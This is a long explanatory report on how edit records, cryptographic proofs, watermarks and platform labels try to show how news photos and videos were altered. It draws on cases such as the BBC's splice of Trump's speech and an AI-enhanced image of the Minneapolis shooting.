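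The head of the BBC and its top news executive resigned, and Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion. The BBC's lawyers called the splice "ordinary editing" to fit a 70-minute speech into 12 seconds. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz rejected that description and allowed the defamation claim to proceed. He wrote that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different" (Inquisitr, *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed*, 2026). He did not rule on the merits (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026).

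On 1 December the BBC told the court that any implications of the clip were "true or substantially true", arguing that Trump's speech did help incite the attack. Klasfeld (2026), in *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump's Jan. 6 speech 'accurate'*, contrasts this with the earlier apology. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a clip can misrepresent how someone spoke and still leave viewers with a correct belief about the speech's effect. Deciding whether this clip did so requires evidence about 6 January, which no edit log would contain.

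Trump must also prove actual malice, meaning that the BBC knew the clip was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Kuntz wrote that the edit itself could make that allegation plausible, so an edit log can be evidence of intent, but it is weak evidence without the surrounding facts. Twelve seconds is about 0.3% of a 70-minute speech, so any clip of that length leaves out nearly all of it. A fair clip might also join two distant passages, perhaps with a flash or a line of narration to mark the gap.

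### AI enhancement of the Minneapolis shooting

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. A bystander filmed the shooting, but the crucial part of the picture is dark and blurry when enlarged. Someone used AI to "enhance" one frame, and the altered image spread across social media and reached the floor of the US Senate (AFP, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

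Lead Stories (2026) found the source frame 63 seconds into the video and compared it with the enhanced image, which contained details the AI had invented. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that one agent has no head or hands and that a leg blends into a gun on the ground. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) also cites the missing head as a sign that the image was altered. A better model would have drawn a plausible head, which would have made the invented details harder to spot.

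A log for the Minneapolis image would have shown that the frame was opened and then enhanced with AI. That entry is a useful warning, but the protest video's log has the same one for its denoiser. Whoever made the image may only have wanted a clearer picture, in which case the edit was material but not meant to deceive. The image broadly matched the real shooting, but the details around a gun matter a great deal in a picture of a shooting.

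The cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, also aired a portrait of Pretti that an AI model had altered, including by broadening his shoulders. The channel said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been altered, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). It later replaced the image in its online video and added an editor's note, which Fox News quoted. A signed record could have helped if it had stayed attached to the portrait as it spread online, because even an entry saying only "enhanced, with AI" would have given staff a reason to look for the original.

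### Phone cameras and the missing original

An edit log needs a starting point, which is hard to define for phone cameras. Even a simple digital photograph is partly an estimate, because most sensors measure only red, green or blue light at each pixel, and software calculates the other two values from neighbouring pixels.

When someone takes a picture, a phone typically combines a rapid series of frames, some of which it may have captured before the person pressed the button. It aligns the frames and averages them to reduce noise. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging nine frames leaves about a third of the noise in a single frame. The phone may also combine short exposures, which preserve bright areas, with longer ones, which preserve shadows. It then sharpens edges and adjusts colours, sometimes treating faces and skies differently from the rest of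 the scene. For video, many phones also shift and crop each frame to steady the picture.

The finished picture may therefore not match any single frame. If a protester's arm moves during the series, the software has to choose one position or blend several. Whitecotton told Putterman that many new phones automatically remove red eye and make sure people aren't blinking. So a phone could do in a moment roughly what the Princess of Wales seems to have done by hand. A log might list the phone's picture as a camera capture with no edits, and hers as a composite.

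The IPTC's list of digital source types has a separate code for pictures that a camera merged from several frames. The code shows that frames were merged, but not whether merging them changed anything a viewer would care about. Phones usually discard the separate frames, and the raw files that some phones save are already merged, so there may be no earlier version to compare with the signed "original" that the manufacturer's software produced.

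### Editing rules for news photographs

News organisations had to decide which edits were acceptable long before signed records existed. The AP rules that Putterman quotes mostly cover specific operations. Photographers may crop and make minor colour adjustments when clear reproduction requires it. They may not blur backgrounds, remove red eye, or change contrast or colour enough to substantially alter the original scene. In 2023 the AP also barred its staff from using generative AI to add or remove elements in photos, video or audio.

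Rules about editing operations are easy to apply, but they can forbid harmless edits. Removing red eye, for example, usually makes people look more like they did in person. If a phone removes it automatically, a photographer could break the AP rule against it without opening an editing program.

The US National Press Photographers Association's code of ethics focuses on the effects of edits, telling members not to manipulate images or sound in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. This rule covers the slowed Pelosi video and arguably the compilation of her stumbles, but somebody has to judge each case.

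The World Press Photo contest combines the two approaches. Its 2026 rules, in *What counts as manipulation*, allow only single-frame photographs, which rules out multiple exposures and stitched panoramas, even those stitched in the camera. Entrants may crop out extraneous details, but they may not otherwise add, move or remove people or objects, and the organisers exclude pictures that break this rule. Changes of colour or contrast are harder to assess, so the organisers refer suspected breaches to a jury, which decides whether a change is significant.

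The contest bans generative fill, which adds or replaces parts of a picture. It also bans AI enlarging tools, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, on the grounds that they introduce new information. It allows denoising "up to a certain extent", which the organisers and jury determine. The protest video's denoiser might therefore be acceptable in one picture but not in another, even with the same settings.

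Some of the contest's rules cover what happens before there is a file to edit. Photographers must not stage events to mislead, and their captions must disclose any directions they gave to people in the picture. An edit log would not reveal a breach of either rule.

### Recording more detail

One response is to make logs more informative. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited and, where possible, thumbnails of the earlier versions. This would help to defeat an attack they describe, in which someone takes a genuine photograph, uses a generative AI tool to erase an insignificant detail, and lets the tool sign a truthful record of the change. A site that shows only "AI-generated or modified" then makes the photograph look fake. If the site also marked the edited region and showed a thumbnail of the original, viewers could see that the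 change was trivial.

The same display would have exposed the changes to Pretti's portrait, and a list of time ranges would have exposed the gap in the Trump clip. Thumbnails work less well for footage that an editor has cut out, since they can't show what a speaker said in a missing sentence. A thumbnail of an earlier version could also harm a witness by revealing a face that the editor had blurred. A documentary may contain thousands of edits, and few viewers would read them all.

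### Keeping the original for comparison

Fact-checkers could establish what had changed in most of these cases because they could compare the altered version with the original. Associated Press (2019) journalists played the slowed Pelosi video alongside footage from C-SPAN, the channel that broadcast the speech. Lead Stories had the frame from the Minneapolis video. Experts had no original of the royal photograph to examine and could say only that it was probably a composite.

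Since 2014, World Press Photo has required photographers whose entries reach the second-to-last round of its contest to submit the original camera files for comparison, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. This makes it much harder to hide an edit, but the jury still has to decide whether a change of colour is significant. In the *Panorama* case, the full speech is public, but the parties are still arguing in court two years after the broadcast.

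An original may also be unavailable for good reasons. A newsroom that has promised to protect a witness can't publish the unblurred interview. It could show the file to an outside reviewer, but viewers would then have to trust the reviewer. The original also depends on where the camera was pointed and when recording started. If the reporter at the protest began filming after the police charge, even the full 95 seconds would not show the charge.

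### Classifying edits by their effect on meaning

A program could try to sort edits by how much they change the meaning instead of which tool made them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose synthetic media guidelines 18 organisations support, favours a limited version of this. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content* considers a comprehensive definition of a material AI edit probably impossible, because meaning depends so much on context, but still recommends identifying high-stakes categories. The uses it lists as typically material include photorealistic content, content about elections and current events, and changes that show people doing or saying things they didn't. It lists colour correction and noise removal as typically immaterial.

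The organisation itself says, as an exception, that colour correction could be material if someone used it to change a politician's skin colour. The Minneapolis image is also hard to classify. The tool was supposed to make a blurry frame clearer, which sounds cosmetic, but the frame showed a current event and the result misplaced parts of people's bodies.

Software could extend the idea to edits without AI, for example by comparing transcripts or counting the people in each version. Such comparisons would probably catch a repainted banner and might flag the sentence cut from an interview. The *Panorama* clip would be harder to assess. A program could detect that 55 minutes were missing, but it would then have to predict what viewers would infer from hearing the two passages together and judge whether the rest of the speech supported that inference.

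An edit can also become important after it is made. Cropping a shop sign from the edge of the protest video is harmless until someone disputes which street the police were in.

Specialists disagree on the vocabulary. C2PA's glossary reserves "editorial" for changes of meaning, whereas Young and colleagues use it for minor touch-ups and call the removal of a person "non-editorial". Laws that exempt minor editing from labelling need a workable distinction between minor edits and changes of meaning. So do cryptographic schemes that prove a file went through only permitted edits, because people have to decide which edits to permit.

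### Leaving the judgement to viewers

The remaining option is to give viewers the facts and let them decide. Partnership on AI supports this because it avoids concentrating "normative power in the hands of a few companies". In its example, residents see a picture of a fire at their town hall and can easily check that someone made it with an AI tool, so they know it is safe to attend an event there. This works well because the residents need only one fact about the picture's origin.

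Viewers usually need to know more than whether footage is real. In *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) imagine a social media user who stops at a possibly genuine video of someone making a plausible claim. They consider provenance necessary infrastructure, but argue that belief also depends on factors such as emotion, temperament and how organisations manage their brands. Their article is an opinion piece and does not test how viewers use edit records.

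The log for the Trump clip would have shown a gap of nearly 55 minutes, but even a careful viewer would have had to watch or read most of the 70-minute speech to judge whether the 12 seconds summarised it fairly. Few people will do that for a clip in a documentary, so most would still depend on the judgement of the broadcaster or a fact-checker.

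## Proving that only permitted edits were made

A C2PA record is only accurate if editing programs report their own work truthfully. Cryptographers have developed an alternative that uses a set of permitted edits, fixed in advance. The publisher provides a mathematical proof that the published file came from a signed original through those edits alone. Viewers still have to trust the camera, but not the editing program. A program that misreports its edits can still repaint a banner in a video, but it can't produce a valid proof for the result unless the permitted set allows repainting.

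A newsroom that edited a picture to protect someone can't publish the signed original for comparison. Most recent systems therefore use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a publisher prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it.

### Hiding the original

Call the original x, the published file y and the set of permitted edits F. The publisher proves this statement:

*I know an original x, a valid camera signature on x, and an edit f in F such that y = f(x).*

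The word "know" matters because a valid signature exists in principle for every possible picture, but only someone with the camera's key can find it.

A zero-knowledge proof must meet three conditions. An honest publisher can always produce a proof that passes. A publisher who doesn't know a suitable original has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. And the proof reveals nothing about x beyond what viewers can work out from y and the statement. Cryptographers establish the last condition by showing that a program that has never seen x, but controls the system's set-up, could produce proofs that nobody can tell apart from real ones.

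Suppose a photograph is a single row of four pixels, with brightness values of 52, 60, 61 and 200, and a bystander occupies the fourth. The camera signs a hash of all four values. The newsroom crops out the bystander and publishes 52, 60 and 61. A viewer can't check the camera's signature directly, because computing the hash requires the missing value. So the newsroom proves that it knows a fourth value that, added to the end of the published three, gives a row the camera signed. The viewer learns that the three pixels are genuine without learning the value of the fourth.

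If a forger changes the 61 to 90, the proof requires a signed row that begins 52, 60, 90. The camera never signed such a row, so the forger cannot build a valid proof.

To make the proof, software translates the crop, the hash and the signature check into equations that use only addition and multiplication. The newsroom's computer solves them with the secret values and condenses the solution into a proof. The viewer's software then runs a short check that a false solution would almost certainly fail.

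### From tiny pictures to large photographs

*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) presented the first working prototype. An administrator chooses the permitted edits and generates three keys: one for editing programs to make proofs, one for viewers to check them, and a secret one for cameras to sign with. Each edit produces a new proof that also covers the earlier edits, so the viewer checks only the latest proof. The prototype allowed cropping, rotation, flipping, transposing, and changes to brightness and contrast. It rejected every forbidden change, even to a single bit, but took about five minutes per edit on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

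*ZK-IMG* (2022) extended the method to high-definition pictures. It also lets a publisher keep the edited picture secret for a time. For example, a government could photograph a secret meeting and immediately publish a hash of the edited picture, with a proof that the picture came from a signed original. When the government released the picture years later, anyone could confirm that it already existed when the proof was published.

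Datta, Chen and Boneh's *VerITAS* extended proofs to photographs of 30 megapixels, about the resolution of a professional camera. Proving the edit took less time than proving the hash. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) report in *HyperVerITAS* that VerITAS needed 10.25 minutes to prove the hash of one colour channel and another 3.37 minutes to prove a conversion to greyscale, and that it used 75 to 120 gigabytes of memory.

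Proving a SHA-256 hash, the kind C2PA files commonly use, takes so much computation that these systems use other hash functions. Cameras would have to sign those hashes too, so a proof can't simply start from a current C2PA camera's signature.

Other systems need less memory. VIMz, which appeared at about the same time as VerITAS in 2024, uses a technique called folding, which repeatedly merges two sets of equations into one of the same size. The computer can then work through a large picture row by row without holding all the equations at once. TilesProof-MT divides the picture into tiles. Greiner and colleagues' own system, HyperVerITAS, treats an edit as a matrix calculation:

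y = A·x + e

Here A selects the pixels to keep, and e adds fixed values. If the edit crops the bystander out of the four-pixel photograph, A keeps the first three pixels. If it covers the bystander with white instead, A sets the fourth pixel to zero and e adds 255 to it. Two such edits can be combined into one larger matrix calculation, so a crop followed by a greyscale conversion needs only one proof.

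Greiner and colleagues compared the systems on a laptop by cropping away half of each photograph. HyperVerITAS was the fastest at 33 megapixels, taking 6.7 minutes, but its proof was about 363 megabytes. The uncompressed original is about 100 megabytes, so the proof keeps the original private but saves no space. Another version of HyperVerITAS makes proofs of about 55 kilobytes, but it ran out of memory above 8 megapixels. VIMz produced an 11-kilobyte proof in just under two hours.

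A system can also leak the original image through data it publishes alongside the proof. Converting a colour pixel to greyscale involves rounding, and VerITAS publishes the rounding error for each pixel. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could combine these errors with the greyscale image to reconstruct the original with high fidelity. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

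### Why compressed video is costly to prove

Video has far more pixels than a still image, and publishers almost always compress it with a lossy format such as H.264. *Eva* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system for proving edits to such video.

With lossy compression, the viewer never receives the exact pixels that the editor produced. Suppose the encoder divides a value of 103 by 10 and stores the rounded result, 10. The viewer's player multiplies it back to 100. A proof about the value 103 would fail if the viewer's software tested it against 100. The software could accept any value within a set threshold, but a forger could then make small changes within that threshold. The publisher therefore has to prove that the encoder turned the edited video into exactly the published file.

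An H.264 encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It predicts each block from parts of the video it has already encoded, and subtracts the prediction. It then converts the difference into frequencies, rounds them and packs the result into as few bits as possible. Searching for a good prediction is complicated, and proving every step of the search would be extremely slow.

Eva avoids proving the search. The viewer's software can recover the prediction and the rounded values from the published file. The publisher only has to prove that these values result from subtracting the prediction from the hidden edited block, then converting and rounding the difference. In the example above, the proof shows that a hidden number rounds to the 10 in the file, without revealing that the number was 103.

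Even so, the published figures imply about 36 billion equations for one minute of 1280 by 720 video. Eva folds them in batches of 256 blocks. Generating a proof for that minute, with no edits applied, took about two and a half hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Zhang and colleagues tested greyscale conversion, brightness, colour inversion, overlays, cropping and cutting on a much smaller clip of 256 frames, where proving each edit took roughly four minutes.

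Cutting a clip down doesn't make the proof much faster to produce, because the proof has to cover the whole signed original. In the small test, removing half the frames took as long to prove as removing none. At Eva's speed, a broadcaster that used 12 seconds of a 70-minute speech would need more than a week to prove where those seconds came from. A camera could reduce that time by signing its footage in short segments.

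| System | Test | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | Photo, 128 × 128 pixels, one edit | 4-core desktop, 32 GB memory | 5 min | 2.7 KB | 0.5 s |
| ZK-IMG | Photo, 1280 × 720 | 64-core server, 512 GB | About 5.5 min | 7–15 KB | 6–10 ms |
| VerITAS | Photo, 4 megapixels, half cropped | Laptop, 36 GB | 4.5 min | 940 KB | 19 s |
| VIMz | Photo, 33 megapixels, half cropped | Same laptop | 1 h 52 min | 11 KB | 0.5 s |
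| TilesProof-MT | Photo, 33 megapixels, half cropped | Same laptop | 30 min | 129 KB | 5 min |
| HyperVerITAS | Photo, 33 megapixels, half cropped | Same laptop | 6.7 min | 363 MB | 63 s |
| Eva | Video, 1 minute at 1280 × 720, no edit | 16-core desktop, 64 GB, graphics card | 2.6 h | 448 bytes | 114 s |

The sizes and checking times for ZK-IMG come from the blog post *zk-IMG … Fighting Disinformation* (2022). The tests used different computers and edits, so only the four laptop rows are closely comparable, and VerITAS was tested on a smaller photograph. Even so, proving time has fallen sharply, from about 18,700 microseconds per pixel with PhotoProof to about 5.5 with Eva.

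Checking Eva's 448-byte proof takes about 7 milliseconds, which Zhang and colleagues present as feasible for a phone. But the viewer's software must first hash the data it recovered from the video, which took 114 seconds for a one-minute clip on the desktop. Hashing the original for the camera's signature took 82 seconds on the same machine, so a camera of similar speed couldn't hash video as fast as it recorded it.

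Eva's proof covers the picture but not the sound, so someone could replace a speaker's voice without affecting the proof. The proof also applies only to one compressed file, so it no longer applies if a platform recompresses the video. The platform can't make a new proof without the signed original.

### Newer video systems

*Two-Level IVC* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises Eva for working only with H.264, using up to 60 gigabytes of memory, and using a type of signature that doesn't fit C2PA. The paper's own system works on uncompressed pixels. It proved a greyscale conversion of one 1280 by 720 frame in 69 seconds, using 1.1 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card. The proof was about 30 kilobytes and took 0.7 seconds to check. At that rate, a minute of video at 30 frames per second would take about 34 hours to prove.

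Working on uncompressed pixels makes the system independent of any video format, but it seems to leave the final compression outside the proof, which is the problem Eva was designed to solve. The link to the camera also looks weak. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the calculation compares only the first block of the first frame with the camera's credential, and it isn't clear what ties the remaining blocks to the camera.

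The system can also prove that a neural network ran correctly on a video, so a newsroom could in principle include a particular AI denoiser, with particular settings, in the permitted set. The proof would show that the newsroom had used that denoiser with those settings, but not whether the denoiser had added false letters to a blurred sign.

In *zk-Cinema*, Frolov, Guo and colleagues (2026) write common video edits as matrix multiplications, much as HyperVerITAS does for photographs, and store the video in a form that reduces the computation needed for proofs. They built a complete system for proving edits to signed video and describe its speed and scale as competitive with earlier work.

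Zero-knowledge proofs can also keep details in a C2PA record private. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replace a camera's location with a proof that the camera was within a certain distance of a public point. The newsroom could show that its reporter filmed near the square where the protest took place without revealing whose balcony the reporter used. These proofs take seconds to make and milliseconds to check because they involve a few numbers instead of millions of pixels. Awan and Collomosse apply the same method to fingerprints to help catch someone who copies a watermark from one picture into another.

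### Signatures that allow removal

If the only permitted edit is removing something, a redactable signature can prove that the edit was permitted with much less computation. In a simple version, the camera divides a picture into blocks, hashes each block together with its own random number, and signs the list of hashes. To remove a bystander, the newsroom deletes the blocks that show the person, along with those blocks' random numbers, but leaves their hashes in the list. A viewer hashes the remaining blocks with their random numbers, combines the results with the leftover hashes and checks the original signature. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing what a deleted block showed and checking the guess against its hash, as they can for redacted assertions in C2PA.

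*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) develops croppable signatures for JPEG pictures. It argues that zero-knowledge systems allow more kinds of edit, including scaling, compression and blurring, but have larger proofs and take longer to check. Croppable signatures may be enough for a news agency that only crops. The simple version described above allows cropping only by whole blocks, though, and ordinary recompression would change every block's hash.

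### Watermarks that break under tampering

A semi-fragile watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself. It survives permitted processing, such as compression, but breaks when someone changes the content, and it needs no separate proof.

Some designs rely on relationships that compression tends to preserve. Suppose two blocks of a picture have values of 47 and 30 at the same frequency. If JPEG compression rounds both to the nearest multiple of 25, they become 50 and 25, and the first is still larger. Replacing a face would probably reverse many such relationships. A related method, robust hashing, leaves the picture untouched and signs a summary of relationships like these.

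The tolerances can be narrow. One robust hash that Naveh and Tromer list allows compression, rotations below 2 degrees, and crops and scaling below 10%. They found that most methods of both types sometimes reject authentic pictures or accept altered ones. An attacker who knows what a method measures can also look for a forgery that doesn't change those measurements.

FaceSigns, a newer watermark, uses neural networks to embed a message that should survive compression but become unreadable after someone replaces a face. Zhang and colleagues group it with methods that allow only a limited set of changes and can produce false results. A watermark that responds mainly to faces may well stay readable after someone repaints a banner, and blurring a witness's face could make it unreadable even though that edit is legitimate.

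*PROVES* (2021) signs conclusions about the picture instead of its pixels. Its prototype covers who appears in a photograph and whether it was taken indoors or outdoors. The signature remains valid after scaling, cropping and small rotations, and is meant to fail if someone swaps a face. But it should still verify if someone repaints the banner, because that changes neither the people nor the setting.

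### Who chooses the permitted edits

In PhotoProof, the administrator decides which edits to permit, and viewers have to accept that choice. In Eva, viewers receive a description of the edit along with the proof, and their software accepts or rejects the edit. This gives viewers more control, but the description also reveals where the newsroom cropped or cut, which PhotoProof can hide.

JPEG Trust, a framework from the standards committee behind the JPEG format, also leaves the decision to users, but it works with provenance records and doesn't require zero-knowledge proofs. Software extracts facts about a picture, which the standard calls trust indicators. These might include the signer, the digital source type and the recorded edits. A user or organisation writes a trust profile, a set of conditions for those facts. The software checks the indicators against the profile and produces a trust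 report.

A news agency's profile might accept cropped pictures from cameras on its own list but reject any with generative AI edits. An insurer's might reject every crop, because the missing part could show earlier damage, and also require a date and location. The same photograph could pass the first profile and fail the second without either organisation making a mistake. Even a profile that forbids AI edits will accept an AI-edited picture if the editing program left the edit out of the record.

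Researchers disagree about cropping too. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* proposes a signature that stays valid after cropping, whereas *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* argues that evidence with a fifth of the frame missing should be reported as "not verified".

### Permitted edits that mislead

If the permitted set of edits is too broad, the proof is almost useless. To let editors add subtitles, Eva can prove overlays, which replace chosen pixels with new ones. A forger could use the same operation to put a new slogan on a banner or cover the whole frame with another picture. The proof would still be valid, and viewers would notice only if their software checked the overlay's size and content.

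Small edits can also add up. If the rules allow a crop of up to 5% of the width, ten such crops can remove about 40% of it. Naveh and Tromer suggest that the proof could include a count of the edits so that the rules can limit it. A limit on the total area removed would work better for crops, but a permitted crop could still remove an important detail at the edge of the frame.

Stricter rules don't reliably separate fair cuts from unfair ones. If a broadcaster permitted only one continuous stretch of a recording, that would rule out the BBC's splice of two distant parts of Trump's speech, but also any honest report that joins two answers from an interview. It would still allow the newsroom to start its protest video just after the police charge.

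Hiding the original can make a misleading edit harder to challenge. Viewers of an ordinary crop don't know what was outside the frame, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the publisher answer doubts about forgery without revealing that part. The proof does not require the publisher to keep the original or show it to an outside reviewer.

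## How labels present edits, and what viewers conclude

Few viewers will read a manifest or check a cryptographic proof. They see a label of a few words, which a platform or phone produces from the record by its own rules. The label omits most of the record's detail.

### From five manifests to a few lines

Google Photos has one of the more detailed displays. According to Google, the app summarises the Content Credentials of a photo or video in up to four lines:

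- the origin of the media, such as "Media captured with a camera"
- "Edited with AI tools", for generative edits that create new pixels
- "Edited with non-AI tools", for routine edits such as cropping and rotating
- "May have been edited by AI tools", for edits that another company's app recorded without indicating whether they used AI

The app also names the companies that signed the record, most recent first. Google tells users that none of this shows whether a photo or video is real.

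The newsroom's protest video has five manifests. If Google Photos could read them all, it would probably show one line for the origin of the footage, one for the AI denoising, and one, "Edited with non-AI tools", for the trim, the colour correction and the caption. The same label would cover slowing a politician's speech or cutting the sentence in which an interviewee withdraws a remark. Viewers would not learn which seconds of the recording the editor kept.

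A vague edit record can make a video look more suspicious than a detailed one would. If an editing program logs a colour correction only as "edited", with no digital source type, Google Photos could report that AI tools may have edited the video, although none did.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Labels in social media feeds have little room to describe an edit. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" if their files contained an industry-standard signal of AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes PetaPixel tests in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label.

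The signal in such a file correctly recorded that a generative AI tool had changed some of the pixels, but the label wrongly described the picture as made by AI.

In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Meta acknowledged that retouching tools and other minor modifications had triggered the old label, in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The new wording was meant to cover content either made or edited with AI, according to Partnership on AI's summary of Meta's case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. But PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that Meta had not changed which images received the label. The new label was vaguer, and a photograph with one speck removed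 still had the same one as a picture generated from a text prompt.

Meta changed the system again that September. It now puts "AI info" on a post if signals in the file indicate that someone created the content with AI. If the signals indicate only that someone modified it with AI, the information appears in the post's options menu. Meta notes that even resizing or recolouring an image with AI can leave a signal.

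Labelling modifications only in the menu protects the photographer who removed a speck, but an AI edit that changes a politician's words may also be labelled only there. Meta partly covers such cases by requiring users to label photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that someone has "digitally created, modified or altered". Taken literally, that wording covers nearly every news clip, although Meta's examples are all of digitally created content. The requirement doesn't apply to images, and someone who posts a deepfake to deceive people has little reason to label it, even though Meta may penalise them if they don't.

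Meta also has a "High risk AI" label, which depends on more than how the content was made. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Meta should have applied it to an AI video that posed a material risk of misleading the public on an important matter at a critical time. A manifest doesn't record that risk, so somebody has to judge it from the video and its context. Meta's rule for advertisements also requires judgement, since it covers images that Meta's generative tools created or "materially edited", for example by generating a new background.

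### YouTube's camera and AI labels

YouTube labels some camera footage as well as AI content. It launched its "Captured with a camera" label in October 2024 (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024). The label appears in a video's expanded description. To get it, the creator must film with a device or app that supports C2PA version 2.1 or later, and the record must reach YouTube intact. According to YouTube, saving the file to a phone album without C2PA support may be enough to break the chain of provenance.

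Editing the picture or sound also disqualifies a video, but YouTube's guidance is inconsistent on how strictly this applies. It requires "no edits to sounds or visuals", but also lists "significant alterations to the video's core nature or content" as something to avoid. Under the stricter wording, colour correction alone would disqualify the protest video. A trim is harder to classify because it removes footage without changing the remaining frames.

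News programmes edit nearly everything they broadcast, so few of their reports could qualify for the label. An unedited clip with a false title could qualify. A recording of a screen showing AI-generated video could also qualify if the camera failed to detect the screen. YouTube acknowledges this risk and leaves detection to camera makers. It also tells viewers that a missing label doesn't mean anyone has modified the video.

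YouTube's disclosure rule for AI content depends on what an edit does. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic content in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or invents a realistic scene. Creators needn't disclose minor edits, which YouTube defines as primarily aesthetic and unlikely to mislead viewers about what happened. Its examples include beauty filters, colour adjustment, background blur, sharpening, upscaling and repair.

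The protest video's denoising would probably count as repair. Sharpening and upscaling are also on the list, but YouTube's definition would seem to require disclosure for a video that included the AI-enhanced frame of the Minneapolis shooting, because the enhancement invented details. The creator would first have to notice that those details were false.

YouTube made its main AI label more prominent in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label for realistic, meaningful AI use now appears directly below the player, or over the picture in short vertical videos. The notice for slight alterations is in the expanded description. YouTube also began adding the label itself when its systems detect significant realistic AI use that a creator hasn't declared.

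Creators can usually remove a mistaken label, but not if the file's C2PA record marks the whole video as AI-made. That mark is accurate only if the editing program records the right code. One of C2PA's own sample manifests gives an enhanced file the code for wholly generated content, so a program that followed it might leave an honest creator with a permanent label. YouTube often adds an "Info from" line that names the signer, so viewers can see where such a label came from.

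If the records are intact and accurate, the two companies' rules would treat four videos as follows:

| Video | Meta's label, based on AI signals in the file | YouTube's AI disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protest video with AI denoising | In the options menu only | Probably a minor edit, so no disclosure |
| Real speech in which AI has changed the speaker's words | In the options menu only, unless the uploader adds a label | Disclosure required |
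| Speech slowed with ordinary software | None | No disclosure, because no AI was involved |
| Protest generated entirely by AI | On the post | Disclosure required |

The slowed speech is more misleading than the denoised protest video, but neither company's AI label would warn viewers about it.

### Signing only AI edits

Platforms can only build labels from what phones and editing programs record. At its launch in early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 added Content Credentials only to photographs edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) found no C2PA data in an unedited photo from the S25 Ultra. A photo edited with Samsung's AI tool for removing lens flare had both a C2PA record and a visible watermark.

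PetaPixel objected that signing only AI-edited photos gives dishonest users a reason to delete the record. A checking tool can't distinguish an AI-edited Samsung photo without its record from an ordinary Samsung photo, which never had one. If the phone signed every photo, deleting the record would also remove the evidence that the picture came from a camera.

Samsung seems to have kept the policy. In August 2025 it extended Content Credentials to its other phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, but SamMobile (2025) describes them as a history of the AI edits made in Samsung's Gallery app. *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) still described the credentials that November as added to images edited with certain AI features. It doesn't discuss ordinary photos, so Samsung may have changed the policy on newer models.

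Gangwar and AssembleDebug also found unfinished code for a setting that would let users turn off the visible watermark. The phone would first warn users that they are responsible for obeying any labelling laws. Samsung may never release the setting. If it does, the C2PA record may be the only sign of AI editing in some photos, and users can easily remove that record.

Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo from its camera app. Lynch and Hanna explain that when people see labels only on AI content, they wrongly assume that unlabelled content is not AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google therefore wants to separate media with verifiable evidence of how it was made from media without it. But for pictures that arrive without credentials, Google Photos follows a rule closer to Samsung's. It adds a record if the user makes an AI edit, but not if the user only crops.

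Signing every photo doesn't ensure that platforms will label it correctly. IPTC reports that the Pixel 10 gives ordinary photos the code for "computational capture" and photos edited with its AI tools a code for generative editing. Google Photos describes an ordinary Pixel 10 photo as captured with a camera. But Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes X labelling Pixel photos as created with the help of AI when their owners had only pressed the shutter.

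Vít gives no figures and doesn't establish the cause. X may have treated computational capture as AI, or the phone may have recorded AI processing in a particular camera mode. A platform with only one AI label has to decide whether a phone's routine merging and sharpening counts as AI.

### Making a real photograph look synthetic

Attackers can exploit labels that treat small and large AI edits alike. In one example of what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone uses AI to erase a trivial detail from a genuine photograph so that a label makes it look fake. If the photograph showed police charging at a protest, anyone who wanted to deny that this happened could point to the label. The AI program may also add a watermark, and a checking tool that reads only the watermark can't show how small the edit was.

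The attacker has forged nothing, so stronger signatures would not help. Showing the edited region and a thumbnail of the original would expose the trick, but feeds have little space for these details. Young and colleagues therefore want social media platforms to let users download the full manifest or open it in another tool.

The region and the thumbnail are optional, so the attacker can choose a program that records neither. If nobody signed the original photograph, the thumbnail shows only the image that the AI program recorded as its input.

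The manifest may also disappear when a platform recompresses the picture, even if the watermark survives. A public tool that shows only high-confidence results would then show nothing. This would stop the attack, but viewers would also get no warning about a recompressed deepfake.

Meta's current rule offers some protection, because a signal that content was modified does not put a label directly on the post. But an attacker could paste a visible "AI-generated" mark onto a real photograph without using AI. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms develop software to compare visible marks with the signed record.

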